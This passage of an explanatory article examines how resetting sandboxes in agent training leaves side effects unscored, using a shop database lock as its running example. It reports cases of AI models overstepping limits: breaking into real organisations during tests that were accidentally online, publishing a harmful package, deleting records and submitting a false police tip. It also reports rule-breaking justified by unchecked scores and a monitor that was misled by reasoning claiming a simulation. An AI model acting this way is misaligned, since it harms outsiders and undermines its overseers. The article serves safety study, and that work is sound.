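| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Training encourages the first two attempts equally. When the system deletes the second sandbox, the session ends and the lock is released. If the agent left the same lock on a staging database that the shop's programmers share, everyone else who needed the orders table would have to wait. If the score had accounted for that delay, training would have discouraged the second attempt.

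Leaving the harm caused by the lock out of the reward can even favour carelessness. Closing the session takes an extra step, which may occasionally make an agent with a time limit run out of time. If careful attempts pass 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 92 per cent, the careless ones earn more on average. If the reward accounted for the lock, they would earn 0.12 instead of 0.92.

Models sometimes reason openly about what the score doesn't measure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes using a classifier to search the training of Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model available to selected partners, for attempts in which the model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent of attempts, depending on the stage of training. In 42 per cent of the flagged cases,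 the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. In one example, it knew that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but noted that the score depended on the final state of the files.

The flagged share for Mythos 5 was highest early in training and had fallen to 2.0 per cent by the end, which suggests that training does not steadily make the habit worse.

### Scoring what the agent leaves behind

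The locked table does harm only when other people need it, but the lock is already there when the attempt ends. A scoring program could look for open locks, leftover processes and unexpected file changes before the reset, and deduct points for them. A stand-in mail server could count the messages an agent sends. Each check penalizes one kind of side effect, which someone has to anticipate beforehand.

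Developers can also reward restraint directly. Anthropic built training tasks with a legitimate obstacle that makes them impossible, where the agent earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. To measure the effect, Anthropic took Mythos 5 midway through its training and continued with a wider range of such tasks. It then tested how far each version bent the evidence to justify its actions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10:

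| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| After further training with more of these tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

The test used 12 simulated situations and another model as the judge, so the exact numbers matter less than the order. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. The company worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. It now calls that decision a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were a particular cause of laziness.

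### Making deployment resemble training

A developer can also give the finished agent the same kind of sandbox it trained in, without changing the score. Cursor did this with Composer, a coding model it released in October 2025. It trained Composer with the tools that agents use in its product, in sandboxes built on the infrastructure that already ran its cloud agents.

One advantage of matching an agent's sandbox to its training environment is that its habits carry over, since commands, tools and restrictions work as they did in training. For example, an agent that has learned to work without internet access won't waste time trying to download packages.

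Matching the training setup also prevents some of the problems that the score didn't measure. If the shop's agent has its own cloud sandbox and its own copy of the database, a forgotten lock disappears when the task ends, as it did in training. Nobody has to wait, so it was right to leave the lock out of the score.

This stops being true for anything that leaves the sandbox. Suppose the agent's fix to the checkout code opens a database transaction but doesn't close it when a customer's card is declined. The tests use only valid cards, so they pass. Once the owner merges the code, every declined card can leave part of the live shop's database locked, and deleting the agent's sandbox won't fix that.

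A published package, a sent email and a migration run on the live database all leave the sandbox in the same way. Some problems take months to appear, such as code that works but is hard for the next programmer to change. The operator therefore still needs to check work when it leaves the sandbox, and that check has to cover more than the training score did, because rerunning the same tests would miss the declined cards again.

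A close match may also make it harder for a model to recognise a real system. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulated, its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. If the shop's sandbox looks exactly like a training environment and someone accidentally gives it the live database's password, the agent would have little evidence that the customers are real.

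### Training on state that lasts

The other response is to stop resetting after every task, so that the agent has to work with whatever it left behind. The idea comes from robotics, where a person often has to put everything back by hand. In *Leave No Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do the task and a second to return the robot to its starting state. The second policy also learned to estimate how likely it was to succeed, and the system stopped the task before the robot took an action that looked too hard to undo. This reduced the number of manual resets in simulated tasks.

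For the shop, training on lasting state could mean giving the agent three tasks in a row on one database. After the rounding error, it has to write a report on refunds and then add a search box for old orders. Both of the later tasks need the orders table:

| Task | Score if the agent closes its session | Score if it leaves the table locked |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rounding error | 1 | 1 |
| Write the refund report | 1 | 0 |
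| Add the search box | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** |

The lock now lowers the total score by two points, but this loss counts against the first task only if training uses the total. If training scores each task separately, the agent still earns full marks for the attempt that left the lock and loses points on two attempts in which it did nothing wrong.

The best-known environments of this kind from 2025 and 2026 seem to be for testing models rather than training them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine business, where they order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each step is easy, but an early mistake affects everything that follows. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date. State lasts throughout a run and resets before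 the next one.

A test can also imitate lasting state by including things that others seem to have left behind. In one simulated attack scenario, Anthropic let the model find a message board with notes from other agents. Such a test stays easy to repeat, but anything the agent itself leaves behind has no later consequences. Anthropic says it is now adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns and several agents at once. Ang and colleagues argue that the branching and safety mechanisms that protect data from agents are also critical for training better agents.

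### Who left the lock?

Lasting state makes attempts hard to compare. If Monday's attempt starts with a clean database and Tuesday's starts with a locked table, a lower score on Tuesday is weak evidence about the agent's ability. Developers can make the comparison fair by copying the whole database and starting each series of tasks from the same copy. In a series of three tasks, the reset then comes after the third task instead of the first, but a problem that would appear in a fourth task still doesn't affect the score.

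The next problem is identifying which action caused the harm. The total in the table above shows only that something went wrong in the second series, so training would discourage everything the agent did in that series, including its correct work on the rounding error. Separating the harmful action from the harmless ones takes many more attempts.

Sharing the database between several agents makes this worse. Lock conflicts are fairly easy to trace because PostgreSQL can show which session holds a lock. It is much harder to trace a problem when one agent copies a faulty program while another is repairing it, as happened in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, because neither agent's actions look wrong on their own.

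Agents can also damage the environment so badly that they learn nothing from later attempts. If one deletes the customer table, every later task that needs the table fails until somebody restores it, which is itself a reset. Less serious damage may lead agents to learn the wrong behavior. An agent that keeps running into old locks might learn to end any session that blocks it. That works well in a training database full of abandoned sessions, but in the shop's live database it could cut off a colleague halfway through a correction.

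Training on long series of tasks also produces fewer scores. Suppose each task takes ten minutes and the developer has 64 sandboxes. In 100 minutes, training with a reset after every task produces 640 separately scored attempts, while training on series of ten tasks produces 64 total scores, each harder to interpret. A mixture seems more practical, with short tasks for most of the training and a smaller number of long series to catch what the short ones miss.

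None of this justifies training on a real shop. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions that may fail, and the failures would hurt real customers.

### Four tests that were online by mistake

Developers' tests also depend on isolation, which was missing in four cases in 2026. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, from January, in runs the first search had missed.

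All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

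| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly called them simulated | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and reached a real company's database |
| An internal research model | Took the internet for a complete replica | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised its target was real |
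| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Copied user data and deleted records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated them as part of the exercise | Broke into outside systems and tried eight times to abort the task |

Resetting the test sandboxes could not have undone any of this. The public repository removed the package within an hour, but other people's machines had already installed it.

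Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its view. It replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that suited their task and had been willing to cause harm to complete it. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had pursued goals of their own. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

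### Isolation that nobody had checked

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models from reaching live systems, and they didn't have to break out of the test environment to do so.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

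- They verify before every test that the sandbox has no internet access, unless the test needs it.
- Under close supervision, they have the model itself look for a way out of the sandbox, ideally inside a second one, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- They make sure that the task can be solved. An agent whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish.
- They phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
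- They monitor each run and end it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

If a configuration mistake gives a model internet access, the prompt "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to regard real websites as fake. An instruction to stay off the internet would still apply.

The shop's owner can apply the first rule with a short script that runs before each task and tries, from inside the sandbox, to open a public web page and connect to the live database. The agent starts only if both attempts fail. This check would catch a connection that someone has left completely open, but it doesn't prove that every other route is closed.

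A check on individual actions is less dependable as a second layer. Anthropic later ran Claude Code's auto-mode classifier on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, which would probably have been enough to stop both. But it would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal exercise, which its instructions allowed.

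Another monitor, which also read the models' reasoning, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It judged the rest harmless because the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### Nine of 43 runs with the internet switched on

A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. Checking the connection would therefore not have prevented the incident. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard.

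This test was configured as intended, but it relied on the model to stay within its task, and the model went outside it in about a fifth of the runs.

### A false tip to the police

The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered a wider range of work. It describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier ones.

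Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and sent the form.

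Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. But because it submitted the form on the live page, a false statement went into a murder investigation's tip records. On a copy of the page, nobody would have received it. The list of forbidden actions was a poor substitute for a copy because it didn't include submitting the form.

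Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also moved some public evaluations offline. These tests can no longer reach outsiders, but an offline page may not respond as the real one would, so the tests may reveal less about how an agent behaves on the live web.

### Did resets in training cause this?

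A model trained in sandboxes that reset might learn that consequences don't matter and carry this over to real systems. That could connect these incidents with the locked table. Anthropic's findings are consistent with such an effect but don't establish it.

The closest evidence comes from training tasks on imitation websites. Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025 per cent of its training attempts by saying that the environment was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. These attempts were concentrated in a subset of the tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, and flaws in some of those tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training was not rewarding it.

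This evidence is about whether an environment is simulated, which is separate from whether it resets, since a sandbox with real software can reset and an imitation website can keep its state for months. Neither explanation fits the Opus 4.7 case very well, because the model identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway.

There is better experimental evidence that faulty scoring causes similar behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which an agent could earn rewards by cheating. In a simulated scenario based on another company's incident, a model trained this way carried out an attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the released models tested did so. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to its own incidents. In the spring it had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems, but it missed some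 flawed ones. It looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one.

To test the effect of resets directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same scoring. One copy would get a fresh sandbox for every task, while the other would start each task in the sandbox as it had left it. Researchers could then have both work on an unfamiliar shared database and count the locks, stray processes and broken tables each leaves behind.
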